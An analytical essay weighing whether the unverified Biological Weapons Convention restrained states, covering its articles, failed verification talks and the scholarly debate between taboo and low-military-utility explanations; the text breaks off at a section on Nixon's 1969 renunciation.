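# Did the Unverified Ban on Biological Weapons Constrain States?

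## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and what it cannot check

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire disease-causing organisms and toxins for hostile purposes. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and was the first disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Nearly every state has joined. The treaty had 189 states parties (states that have ratified or acceded to it and are fully bound by it) in April 2026, according to the news report *Armes biologiques* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026), and *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) gave the same figure in November.

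Almost every government has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty provides for no verification, meaning agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, by which parties check that others comply. The largest known biological weapons program grew up under it. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, along with Britain and the United States. Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet state had run a massive offensive program from the treaty's early days until that year. Whether the treaty nonetheless changed what states did is a harder question.

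### What the articles require

Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it bans equipment for delivering them for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden germs, a laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine but not to use in a weapon. Analysts call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, explains the criterion's great advantage, which is that the ban covers pathogens nobody has yet discovered and keeps its reach however science changes. But a breach depends largely on intention, which an inspector cannot determine by looking at a culture.

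Article II obliges parties to destroy their existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to transfer prohibited items to anyone, or to help any state or private group make them. Article III is in tension with Article X, which protects the right to exchange the same materials and knowledge for peaceful ends. Exporting and importing countries have argued for decades over which article should take precedence when a government refuses an export licence.

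Under Article IV each party must "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory, which in practice means national law. Guthrie (2025) describes this as a state's duty to enforce a prohibition on itself. The duty covers private companies and universities as well as government laboratories, and it continues after a change of government. This is a sensible way to deal with a rogue firm, but it does nothing when the government itself violates the ban, which is the case that matters most here.

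The treaty offers two remedies for that case. Article V commits parties to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises, and since 1986 any party has been able to call for a prompt consultative meeting. Article VI allows a party to complain to the United Nations Security Council and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an investigation, and all five belong to the treaty. States have seldom used either article. A formal accusation is highly political, as Rissanen notes, and governments have preferred other channels.

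Article I does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had already prohibited in war. The Protocol came out of a 1925 Geneva conference on the arms trade, where France proposed a ban on poison gas in war and Poland suggested adding bacteriological weapons. It did not ban possession, so states could still research, manufacture and store biological weapons. During the Second World War, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all had programs, some of them offensive. Some states had also declared on joining that the Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it first. These states had promised only not to use the weapons first, which gave them a reason to keep some for retaliation. Many have since withdrawn these reservations. The BWC banned the weapons themselves, and in 1996 its parties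 declared that using them would also violate the treaty.

### Why there are no inspections

When Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, its government believed that verification was not technically feasible, but it pressed for a ban anyway. Britain's 1969 draft included a procedure for complaints and investigations. Most delegations received the draft coldly, but attitudes shifted after President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons that November. The Soviet Union had insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons together until it abruptly changed its position in March 1971. By August, the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint text.

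The British view had some merit. Auditors of nuclear and chemical plants can measure what goes into a process and what comes out, and a shortfall suggests that somebody has diverted material. Living organisms reproduce and die, as Guthrie points out, so this material balance is hard to calculate in biology. Biological work is also dual use, meaning that the same things have civilian and military applications. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the equipment and processes for making a medicine can also serve a weapons program, and that an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert program.

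In 1991, as the Cold War was ending and after revelations about Iraq's weapons programs, the parties to the convention appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study what checking was possible from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 potential measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting facilities. They concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty, a much weaker claim than saying they would catch a violator. A special conference in 1994 nevertheless created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol that could include verification measures.

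Those talks stopped in 2001, when the United States refused to support the draft or any other outcome of the group's work. American officials argued that the protocol would not expose violators and would put biodefense work and company secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so this refusal halted it even though a number of delegations wanted to continue. The United States was probably not the only obstacle. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks and served in Geneva during the last stages of the earlier ones, has recalled that states were still far apart on many fundamental issues in the text.

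This history supports calling the BWC an unverified ban, meaning a binding prohibition with no agreed procedure for checking compliance. It does not settle whether the ban is unverifiable, meaning that nobody could check compliance reliably even if the parties agreed to try. Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. The VEREX list is some evidence against that view, but nobody has examined the technical side thoroughly since 1993. Guthrie argues that verification is a matter of degree. Doubling the money spent on it does not double anyone's confidence, so governments have to decide how much is enough. This view seems more useful, because a system that would miss a single hidden laboratory might still have detected a program as large as the Soviet one.

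Instead of inspections, the parties rely on written declarations called confidence-building measures. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about laboratories that work with high-risk materials and about abnormal outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added forms on legislation, vaccine plants, and past offensive and defensive programs. By March 1991 only a third of the parties had submitted anything. Guthrie recorded 117 returns for 2025 by 9 December, from roughly three in five parties, making it the sixth record year in a row. Governments still disagree about whether the returns are wholly voluntary or carry some political obligation. Nobody designed them to test compliance, and a government with a secret program can leave it off the form.

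### The attempt to bring verification back

The subject lay dormant for two decades after 2001. A review conference revived it in 2022 by creating a working group. The conference gave the group sixty days of substantive talks over four years to cover seven topics, including compliance and verification. Many officials hoped the group would finish in 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force.

In December 2025 delegates went through a 29-page draft report paragraph by paragraph but did not finish. When the week ended, they were starting page 21 and had agreed on about half the text. Most delegations supported the package. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had blocked consensus in recent years, but admitted that even from inside the room he could not tell whether Russia was offering its constant amendments to improve the report or to use up time. The annual meeting of all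 the parties, held the following week, opened and closed on the same day after Russian procedural objections.

Delegates made substantial progress on the text in two more sessions in 2026 but reached no decision. In February the United States proposed that future verification talks focus on Articles I and II, which cover the ban itself and the destruction of stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include peaceful cooperation under Article X. Delegations also disagreed over whether every verification measure would have to be legally binding. By the end of August, the treaty's secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), that included almost all the passages on what the verification talks might cover. But all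 of this agreement is provisional until the group adopts the whole report. Its last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 must then consider the outcome. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) left open whether delegates had made enough progress to finish on time.

Even if adopted, the draft would make only modest progress. On verification, it would create another working group, which would spend about twenty days a year examining possible measures. Delegates at the December 2025 session estimated that a new organization for the treaty would be a decade or more away even if negotiations on a legal instrument began immediately.

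In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel thought the political signal was worth more than the technical proposal. American officials had for decades met calls for binding verification with tepid statements, and Russia, often the obstructive party, called the plan "brilliant." He also wrote that no specialist sees a way for AI tools to fill the verification gap alone. An American side event in Geneva that December left many aspects of the proposal unresolved. Guthrie raised two central difficulties: whether a shared system could learn from classified information without leaking it, and whether governments would trust a finding when nobody can see how the system reached it. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann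 and Bromley, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes such proposals as largely untested. Software might well pick up hints of a covert program in open sources, but it would still have to infer purpose from them, which human inspectors also struggle to do. The speech has not ended American caution about binding commitments. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation was still raising questions about the term "legally-binding."

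### What it would mean for the ban to have worked

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) claims, as the treaty's supporters often do, that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared and that the BWC played a major part in this. The limited spread is an observation, but crediting the BWC for it requires a comparison with what would have happened if states had signed no such treaty. The ban constrained a state if the state did less than it would have done without the ban, or did the same with greater difficulty or expense.

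The number of members does not show that the convention constrained states, since a government with no interest in biological weapons gives up nothing by joining. The ban may also have held back some governments even though others broke it, so violations do not prove that it had no effect. The count of violators is unreliable because, without inspections, outsiders have had to depend on luck, confessions and war to learn about weapons programs. Yeltsin's admission confirmed the Soviet program, and UN inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's after the Gulf War.

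The ban could have restrained the use of biological weapons, their possession, or open advocacy of them. The 1972 treaty can explain only part of any restraint in use, since the Geneva Protocol had already forbidden use in war for almost fifty years. Possession is the fairest test of the treaty because that is what it newly outlawed. Governments can almost entirely refrain from arguing in public that they have a right to these weapons, or would do well to acquire them, and still violate the ban. Moscow was a depositary of the treaty throughout the years in which it was breaking it. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of violating the BWC through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he produced no documented evidence, but he evidently expected the accusation to do damage.

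Where states showed restraint, the treaty is only one possible cause. Others are a norm, a taboo and low military utility. A treaty is a legal text with a date and a list of members. A norm is a shared standard of what states may do, which they use to judge one another, and it can exist before a treaty or without one. A taboo is a norm backed by revulsion, so officials rule the act out without weighing its benefits. Revulsion at poison as a weapon is much older than the BWC, and the Hague Convention of 1899 had already forbidden armies to use poison or poisoned arms. Military utility is the advantage a government expects from a weapon compared with its alternatives. If military planners expected little from disease as a weapon, that could explain their restraint without law or revulsion.

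These causes are hard to separate because they can all operate at once. If a government finds a weapon useless and repugnant, and has also signed a treaty against it, we cannot tell which of these held it back. The informative cases are those in which only some of the causes were present, such as a government that saw real value in biological weapons but held off, or one that gave them up before any treaty obliged it to.

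Scholars have drawn three conclusions from the record. Some hold that the BWC turned an old revulsion into a norm that shaped the choices of most states. Others hold that states gave up a weapon of little military use that most would have forgone anyway. A third group holds that governments that wanted biological weapons built them regardless of the treaty. If low utility explains why some states abstained and determination explains why others did not, the treaty isn't needed to explain either group's behavior. But a norm could also have restrained many states while failing to restrain a few determined ones. In that case, the size of the treaty's effect depends heavily on how many governments were ever seriously tempted to build the weapons.

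## The case that the ban created a norm that restrained states

Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, has made the fullest case that revulsion keeps governments from using biological weapons. Her article *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley 2023), published on the security website War on the Rocks, starts from the fact that states have rarely used these weapons, even when they had approved the option. The main exception she gives is Japan in the Second World War. She thinks abhorrence explains this record better than military calculation does, and that the BWC strengthened the taboo by writing that abhorrence into law. Her claim about the treaty matters more for judging the ban than her claim that a taboo restrains states, but there is less evidence for it.

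### Why disease seems unlike other weapons

Bentley examines the idea of a taboo in her chapter of Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. She argues that a taboo begins with disgust. Disease is repulsive in itself, and spreading it on purpose is the reverse of what doctors do. The weapon is invisible until symptoms appear, and these are often horrific. People can run from a gunman or leave a burning building, but an infected person carries the danger with them and may pass it on.

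Disgust then leads to what Bentley calls stigmatization. Governments class disease as an abnormal weapon and condemn its users for violating acceptable conduct, regardless of how many people die. The last element she describes is fetishization, which means treating a weapon as an exceptional threat that deserves special priority.

Bentley admits that the perception is not entirely accurate. Anthrax is not contagious, so an attacker could aim it at particular targets, while landmines, which are conventional weapons, kill indiscriminately. This does little to weaken her argument, which depends only on people feeling that disease is different.

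A bigger difficulty is that she defines the taboo in two ways. In her article, it means that actors will not *use* biological weapons, but in her chapter it means that they will not use "or even possess" them. The evidence for a taboo on use is much better. But a government can find biological attack abhorrent and still keep a stockpile for retaliation, so a taboo on use would not show that a ban on possession worked.

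### What American officials thought they were doing

Bentley's book, which has the same title as her article, uses American archives to trace official thinking from the Geneva Protocol through the American weapons program, the Korean War allegations, Nixon's renunciation and the negotiation of the BWC. According to the publisher's description, the archives show that the taboo was "a decisive factor" in both strategy and political rhetoric.

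The United States is a good case because it had a large arsenal to give up, but it is only one government. Officials who call a weapon repugnant may be saying what they think the public wants to hear, so their rhetoric is weaker evidence than a decision that went against military advice. The 1969 deliberations are the hardest part of the record for her to explain, because usefulness weighed heavily in them.

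Bentley's evidence includes a remark by James Leonard, who led the American negotiators of the BWC. Her article has him saying that the agreement would get the taboo "on the books," but the transcript of the remark, from an Arms Control Association press briefing on 16 November 2001, supports her less than the article suggests. Leonard spoke of getting "a norm on the books," as Bentley's later chapter correctly reports, and did not mention a taboo. He was also defending a decision made thirty years earlier, and he knew by then of what he called the Soviet Union's "absolutely atrocious violation," so the remark is not a record of what he thought in 1971.

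Leonard, the chief American negotiator, told the briefing that the real choice had been between a treaty without verification and no treaty. He thought it right to establish the norm first and deal with verification later. Cross and Klotz report in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that he called the result a "gentleman's agreement," and they believe its framers saw value in a rule without enforcement tools. This is decent evidence that Leonard wanted a norm, but it doesn't show that he or his government acted out of disgust.

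Bentley also points to the treaty's preamble, which calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind." The phrase fits her account, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty while expanding its own biological weapons program.

### The theory of weapons taboos

Two political scientists had already developed the theory of weapons taboos by studying other weapons. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traced how poison gas acquired a special status that its cruelty alone does not explain, since shells and bullets are also cruel. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies who could not reply in kind. She argued that fear of retaliation could not explain those cases, and that American leaders had come to see nuclear use as illegitimate. On this theory, a taboo can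 restrain even a leader who does not share the revulsion but expects allies, voters or subordinates to recoil.

The history of gas warfare also shows that a norm can survive being broken on a huge scale. McCauley and Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, draw on Price to describe how delegates to the 1899 Hague conference banned gas before anyone had used it in battle. The ban had no enforcement mechanism, and it collapsed in the First World War, when gas injured about 1.3 million people and killed more than 90,000. Public disgust then pushed governments to renew the ban in the Geneva Protocol. Defenders of the BWC can therefore say that the Soviet violation, however large, did not show that the norm was dead.

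Scholars of international relations disagree over whether treaties restrain states. Cerutti, in *Attributes, compliance and effectiveness of nested regimes*, a doctoral thesis on biological weapons agreements, sorts them into three schools. Realists think that a treaty mostly reflects the power of its members and changes little. Neoliberals think that it can change a government's incentives but not its goals. A third group, which includes the constructivists, thinks that a treaty can change what governments want and how they see themselves. Bentley belongs to this third group. Cerutti finds the statistical link between such conventions and the non-spread of the weapons they cover weak and unsatisfactory, which is a problem for both the neoliberals and the third group.

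Marie Chevrier, an American scholar of biological arms control, addressed this question in a 1995 article, "Impediment to Proliferation? Analysing the Biological Weapons Convention." "Impediment" sets a lower standard than "barrier," since a treaty can impede a weapons program by making it slower or more expensive without making it impossible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's list of her publications, *Marie Chevrier*, also includes a working paper from that year about countering proliferation "by Changing the Incentive Structure." Some of the mechanisms through which an uninspected ban might work involve incentives, which can affect even a government that feels no disgust, so they could operate even if Bentley is wrong about the psychology.

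### How a ban could restrain without inspectors

The most obvious mechanism is domestic law, which Article IV requires, as Lele (2011) stresses in *Moving beyond discussion of national implementation of the BWC*. Once possession is a crime, an official who proposes a weapons program is asking colleagues to break the law, and a ministry lawyer or prosecutor has grounds to object. The Cipher Brief credits the international effort against biological weapons with encouraging such laws worldwide.

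National criminal laws against biological weapons were slow to arrive. Michael Moodie, a former American arms control official, told an Arms Control Association briefing that Washington had sought a commitment to such laws at the 1991 review conference and was still pushing the idea ten years later, which he took as a sign of how little success it had had. The laws that do exist are aimed mainly at private persons and terrorists. The claim that they have stopped a government from starting a program is an inference, and it is doubtful for any state whose courts answer to the leadership.

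A ban can also dissolve the organization behind a weapon. McCauley and Payne report that the American program employed about 3,000 scientists, technicians and other workers at its height. People in a program of that size have careers to protect, and they produce the budget requests and war plans that keep it going. When a government closes the program and then signs a treaty, nobody has a job that depends on reviving it, and officers stop training to use the weapon.

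Some evidence suggests that the loss of a weapons program's specialists is hard to reverse. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, argues in Paxton's collection that the necessary expertise comes from years of shared practice and cannot be recovered from documents alone. A state that disperses its specialists therefore can't rebuild its program just by restoring the funding. But Nixon closed the American program more than two years before the BWC opened for signature, so the treaty could at most have helped keep it closed, which is harder to demonstrate.

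Any program that continues despite the ban has to hide, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that hiding harms its work. To keep the program secret, managers have to divide the work and stop teams from talking to one another, whereas scientists solve problems through open exchange. This is probably the best supported of the mechanisms, because it rests on her study of past programs and applies even to a government with no scruples.

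Two things weaken this as evidence for the BWC. First, governments also hide weapons that no treaty forbids. Leonard noted in *An Essential First Step*, a 2001 article, that the United States had concealed large "black" weapons programs. The ban therefore accounts only for the additional secrecy that an illegal program needs, such as hiding it from friendly governments and from most of the country's own scientists. Second, the BWC never imposed the most disruptive burden, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says comes from inspections, or even the threat of them, because a cheating state then has to halt or move its work and may lose knowledge in the process.

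Illegality should also make the weapon less useful as a threat. A stockpile deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and a BWC party that openly threatened to answer a biological attack in kind, as states could under the Geneva Protocol, would be admitting to a violation. The weapon also brings no prestige. The Cipher Brief calls interest in developing it "the mark of a desperate pariah state or terrorist group."

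Almost by definition, the ban kept states from openly using biological weapons as a deterrent, but we don't know that this changed any government's mind. Nuclear powers already had a better deterrent. A state without nuclear weapons might gain some of the benefit by letting its neighbors suspect a biological program without admitting to one. McCauley and Payne worry about this situation, in which states keep suspicious capabilities that their rivals find threatening.

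Finally, a ban may lead insiders to inform on a secret program. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Cross and Klotz recount that he gave Western intelligence services new insight into the Soviet program. On 14 May 1990, the United States and Britain took their concerns to Moscow, and President George H. W. Bush discussed them with Mikhail Gorbachev at Camp David that June. Because of the treaty, the two governments could formally raise Pasechnik's information as evidence of a breach of law, rather than treat it only as a military secret.

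Pasechnik's defection shows that an insider can expose a program that no inspector has visited. It doesn't show that the treaty made him leave, since people defected from the Soviet Union for many reasons. He also left more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and a very large workforce had kept the secret in the meantime. The other half of the idea, that scientists refuse to join illegal programs, is mostly conjecture. Such refusals would leave few records, so the idea is hard to confirm or refute.

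Supporters also argue that the ban restrained states indirectly, through export controls. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly industrialized countries, coordinates these controls so that its members' companies do not supply chemical or biological weapons programs. Cross and Klotz regard the BWC as the group's foundation. Export controls can make weapons harder to develop even for a state that feels no shame about violating the ban, and they don't require inspections of its laboratories. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, though, because governments set up the group in 1985 in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons.

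### What governments say, and what the United States did not do

Supporters of this view rely heavily on how governments talk about biological weapons. No government today defends them as a legitimate part of its forces, whereas nuclear states parade their weapons and publish doctrines explaining when they might use them. States accused of having biological weapons deny the accusations. Leonard recalled that the Soviet Union vastly enlarged its secret program during the treaty negotiations "while violently denouncing any allegations that it might be cheating."

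States also rely on this standard when they accuse others. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that the American delegation publicly accused Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan on the first day of the 2001 review conference. Sudan had not signed the treaty. Such an accusation makes sense only if the accuser expects the audience to think worse of the accused state, whether or not it has signed.

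Admissions also fit the pattern. Yeltsin acknowledged and renounced the Soviet program in 1992. Nelson Mandela's government disclosed the apartheid state's program in documents submitted under the BWC, after the program had effectively ended in 1993. In both cases, new leaders disowned a previous regime's conduct and did not argue that the weapons had been justified.

Membership in the treaty has also grown. It needed only 22 ratifications to enter into force in 1975, had 143 parties when Leonard wrote in 2001, and has 189 now. The growth shows that joining became the normal thing for a respectable state to do. But high membership may also reflect a selection effect, in which states join agreements that require only what they would have done anyway. The states that Leonard listed as non-parties in 2001, which included Israel, Egypt and other Arab states, give this explanation some support.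 They had dangerous neighbors, so giving up a weapon might have been a sacrifice for them.

The best evidence for a norm is that the United States did not restart its biological weapons program after learning in detail, around 1990, that its main rival, the Soviet Union, had built an enormous biological arsenal in violation of the treaty. Bentley argues that the discovery led other governments to condemn biological warfare more strongly and that no state abandoned the taboo because of it.

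A comparison with the 1940s supports her case. McCauley and Payne explain that Britain and the United States began their wartime programs because they feared that Germany and Japan were developing biological weapons. Suspicion was enough to start an American program in 1941, but half a century later, much firmer knowledge of a rival's program did not lead the United States to start another. The United States could also have withdrawn from the treaty, since Article XIII lets a party do so on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

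Much else had changed between the two dates, however. By 1990 the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and it had concluded in 1969 that it could do without biological ones. The news also came as the Soviet Union was falling apart, and a new Russian president soon promised to end the program, so there was little reason to start an arms race. Both Bentley's theory and the low-utility theory therefore predict American restraint. The case would be stronger evidence if the proof had reached Washington in the middle of the Cold War. The United States did not resume its program when allegations circulated in those years, but an allegation gives a government less reason to act than a defector's testimony does.

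There is also a risk of counting all evidence as support for the taboo theory. Bentley says that the Soviet disclosures strengthened the taboo, and that COVID-19 strengthened it by showing people what a biological attack might look like. She also thinks advances in biotechnology may entrench it. If compliance shows that the taboo is strong, and violation makes it stronger by provoking condemnation, it is hard to say what a weak taboo would look like. The theory can avoid this problem because some events would clearly count against it, such as a government openly claiming a right to biological weapons, or a major power answering a rival's violation with its own program and keeping its allies' support, neither of which has happened.

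Her evidence about the pandemic is less persuasive. It consists largely of official documents that mention norms, including the American biodefense and national security strategies of 2022 and Britain's biological security strategy of 2023. Yet a year after her article appeared, she complained in a chapter that policymakers had reduced norms to "a rhetorical flourish" with little effect on policy. If she is right, the documents show only how governments want to present themselves.

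### What the treaty added to an old revulsion

If the much older revulsion at poison and disease was what restrained states, critics can ask why the BWC should get any credit.

The reply is that the feeling had not prevented governments from acquiring the weapons. McCauley and Payne note that after the First World War, France ran a biological weapons research program from 1921 to 1940, Japan began one in 1929, and the Soviet Union followed in the 1930s. They add that many nations treated the right to retaliate they had kept under the Geneva Protocol as an opening to develop the weapons. They also quote the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, who wrote that the American program began in 1941 "despite the deeply rooted international norm" against poison and disease.

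On this reading, the treaty extended the norm from use to possession and so removed the excuse under which most earlier programs had grown. Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, describes a disarmament treaty as "an agent of change in the international security environment in its own right," and this is the most plausible sense in which the BWC was one.

The reply establishes that the treaty added a needed rule that the older revulsion hadn't supplied, but not that states obeyed the rule because of the treaty. In the most important case, the United States gave up its weapons before the treaty existed. Bentley herself calls the BWC "a good start" but insufficient by itself to uphold the taboo. She would like its members to copy the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which its drafters designed to stigmatize nuclear arms. No nuclear-armed state has joined that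 treaty, which suggests that stigma doesn't easily influence governments that value the weapon.

McCauley and Payne argue that efforts to limit biological capabilities stalled after the verification talks failed in 2001, while the prohibition on use stayed strong or grew stronger. In their view, a disarmament regime had become a taboo mainly against use. They think this is dangerous because a taboo leaves the capabilities in place and makes everyone more afraid of them, which could tempt a frightened government to attack first. Following the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, they hold that arms control should limit what states can do, because nobody can be sure what states intend.

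These critics may underrate the treaty, since the ban on possession is still law and no party openly rejects it. But they do identify the weak point in the reply. Without inspections, the rule against possession is the easiest one for a state to break in secret.

### Whether denial shows anything more than embarrassment

Universal denial is not evidence of restraint if governments deny having biological weapons only because admitting it would be awkward. A state that violates the ban can make the same denial as one that complies, and lying may be easier than complying.

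Defenders of the ban can fairly argue that an admission embarrasses a state only if others accept the standard it has broken; no government is embarrassed to own tanks, for example. Fear of embarrassment is therefore evidence that a norm exists among the people the government wants to impress. Secrecy alone proves little, because states hide many things for ordinary military reasons. Leonard mentions that India denied for years having stockpiles of chemical weapons before acknowledging them. But a government that only wanted to keep a secret could refuse to comment. When it insists that it would never do such a thing, it is endorsing the rule.

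That answer shows that a norm exists, but not that it constrained the state making the denial. The Soviet Union endorsed the rule for two decades and broke it throughout. Its conduct also counts against Bentley's stronger claim, because a taboo is supposed to keep governments from even weighing the act, and a government that builds the weapon and then prepares its denials has plainly weighed it. Bentley concedes that the taboo is "not a perfect restraint," and says that states which break it may go to extraordinary lengths to hide their arsenals. Hiding an arsenal is a burden, so it counts as a constraint in a weak sense even where the taboo has failed. How much weight a government gives that burden depends on how likely it thinks exposure is and on what exposed violators have suffered.

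Embarrassment could still have restrained other states that were mildly interested in biological weapons but decided they were not worth the trouble. These states would have had no program to discover or deny, so outsiders could not distinguish them from states that never wanted the weapons.

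## The case that states gave up weapons of little military use

Glenn Cross and W. Seth Carus, two American analysts of biological weapons, argue in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that governments have gone without biological weapons mostly because they saw little military use in them. Governments readily sign away a weapon they consider useless, especially if signing improves their standing, so low military utility would also explain the treaty's popularity. Cross and Carus say that this low utility "almost certainly outweighs" the taboo that Bentley describes.

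### Small programs and almost no use

Cross and Carus note that most biological weapons programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon, and that nearly all were short-lived and relied on crude means of delivery. Only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread disease on a large scale. Even the Soviet program, by far the biggest, left so little evidence of a doctrine for using its weapons in battle that historians doubt whether the army had one.

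Wartime use has been rarer still. Apart from Japan's attacks on China, the few known incidents were small and achieved little or nothing. Cross and Carus reason that if the weapons had been worth much, somebody would have used them.

Lack of use is weak evidence that biological weapons have little military value. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. A government can value a weapon as a threat or a last resort, or hold back because it fears retaliation. Bentley takes the same lack of use as evidence of abhorrence, and we can't tell from the lack of use alone which explanation is right.

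The small size of the programs is better evidence, since an army that expected biological weapons to be very useful would have hired more than 100 people. The need to hide illegal programs could also have kept them small, but the ban can be only part of the explanation because Cross and Carus also describe programs from before 1975, when no treaty forbade possession.

Cross and Carus admit that in most cases nobody knows why governments started these programs when the weapons were so unpromising. Where records survive, the two often find an influential scientist lobbying for the work, such as Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain or Ishii Shiro in Japan. These men could see that germs might make a weapon but had only vague ideas of what an army would do with it. In some programs, people looked for a military purpose after the work had begun.

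This supports the claim that the weapons had little proven use, but it weakens the claim that usefulness drives decisions. If governments could start programs without a clear military purpose, then judging the weapons to be of little use was not enough to stop them, though a legal ban might have been. Officials can more easily turn away an enthusiastic adviser with a thin military case when the project is also illegal. This is conjecture, but it suggests that a weak ban could matter most when states have little motive to build the weapons.

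Cross and Carus argue that biological weapons have little use on battlefields or in large attacks, but they make an exception for secret killing, because poisoning that looks like natural illness is hard to trace. Since the Second World War, most programs have belonged to intelligence and security services, which wanted to kill individual opponents without being caught. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents secretly against guerrillas.

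### Nuclear weapons as the alternative

The military value of biological weapons depends on what other weapons a government has. Cross and Carus point out that Britain, France and the United States all abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Every Western program had stopped by the end of the 1960s, so the BWC, which came later, cannot have been the cause.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and gave up its offensive biological program later that decade. France had nuclear weapons from 1960 and did not join the BWC until 1984. The French case is especially useful because France gave up biological weapons without being bound by the treaty. The older norm in the Geneva Protocol could still have played a part, since both countries had long belonged to it.

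In earlier research, on which the 2025 article draws, Cross treats the utility of biological weapons as a judgment that officials revise as their circumstances change. American interest in these weapons rose during the Korean War and again early in the Kennedy administration, when planners wanted unconventional weapons for limited wars that would stop short of nuclear use. So nuclear weapons did not make biological ones redundant for every purpose, and the United States had both for more than twenty years.

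The nuclear explanation also applies to only a handful of countries. Most members of the BWC have never had nuclear weapons, and a common worry has been that such states would turn to biological weapons as a "poor man's nuclear bomb." Cross and Carus reply that research on proliferation does not support this, since it does not show states relying on biological weapons as a stopgap while they work toward nuclear ones. If they are right, something other than a nuclear arsenal kept most governments away from biological weapons, perhaps indifference, cost or the norm against them.

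### Why high compliance proves little

If most members gave up nothing by joining, the BWC's good record of compliance may be only a selection effect. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described this problem in a 1996 article, "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaty commitments and concluded that treaties need little enforcement. Downs and his colleagues replied that states may keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them.

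They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By this measure, a treaty that everyone obeys can be worthless. The more a treaty requires its members to give up, the more they can gain by cheating, so deep treaties need stronger enforcement than shallow ones.

Compliance is a poor guide to a ban's effect. Suppose ten states join a ban on some weapon. Eight never wanted it, and the other two build it in secret. Compliance is 80 per cent, but the same two programs would have existed without the ban, so it changed nothing. Now suppose only five never wanted the weapon. Of the other five, three give it up because of the ban and two cheat. Compliance is again 80 per cent, but the ban prevented three programs. An observer who can count only the cheats cannot tell the two cases apart.

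The BWC has no enforcement of its own and, as far as anyone knows, high compliance. Downs and his colleagues' theory predicts this combination for a shallow agreement. It also predicts that a member that badly wants the weapon will cheat if nobody is checking, as the Soviet Union did. Their argument is a reason not to count high compliance as evidence that the treaty constrained states. But it doesn't show that the treaty failed to constrain them, because compliance would look much the same if the BWC had restrained a dozen governments.

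The selection effect is also limited as an explanation for decades of restraint, because what a state wants can change after it joins the treaty. Cross and Carus themselves say that a government's intentions shift with elections, coups, new threats and new advisers. A government that gave up nothing when it signed may have bound a successor that would have wanted the weapons. To know how often this happened, we would need to know how much governments valued the weapons, and for most of them no such record is open.

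### What American officials concluded in 1969

The best-documented exception is Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002) examines how the administration reached this decision and extended it to toxins. Many of the secret papers are now public, so we can see how officials weighed the weapons' usefulness against other considerations before the BWC existed.

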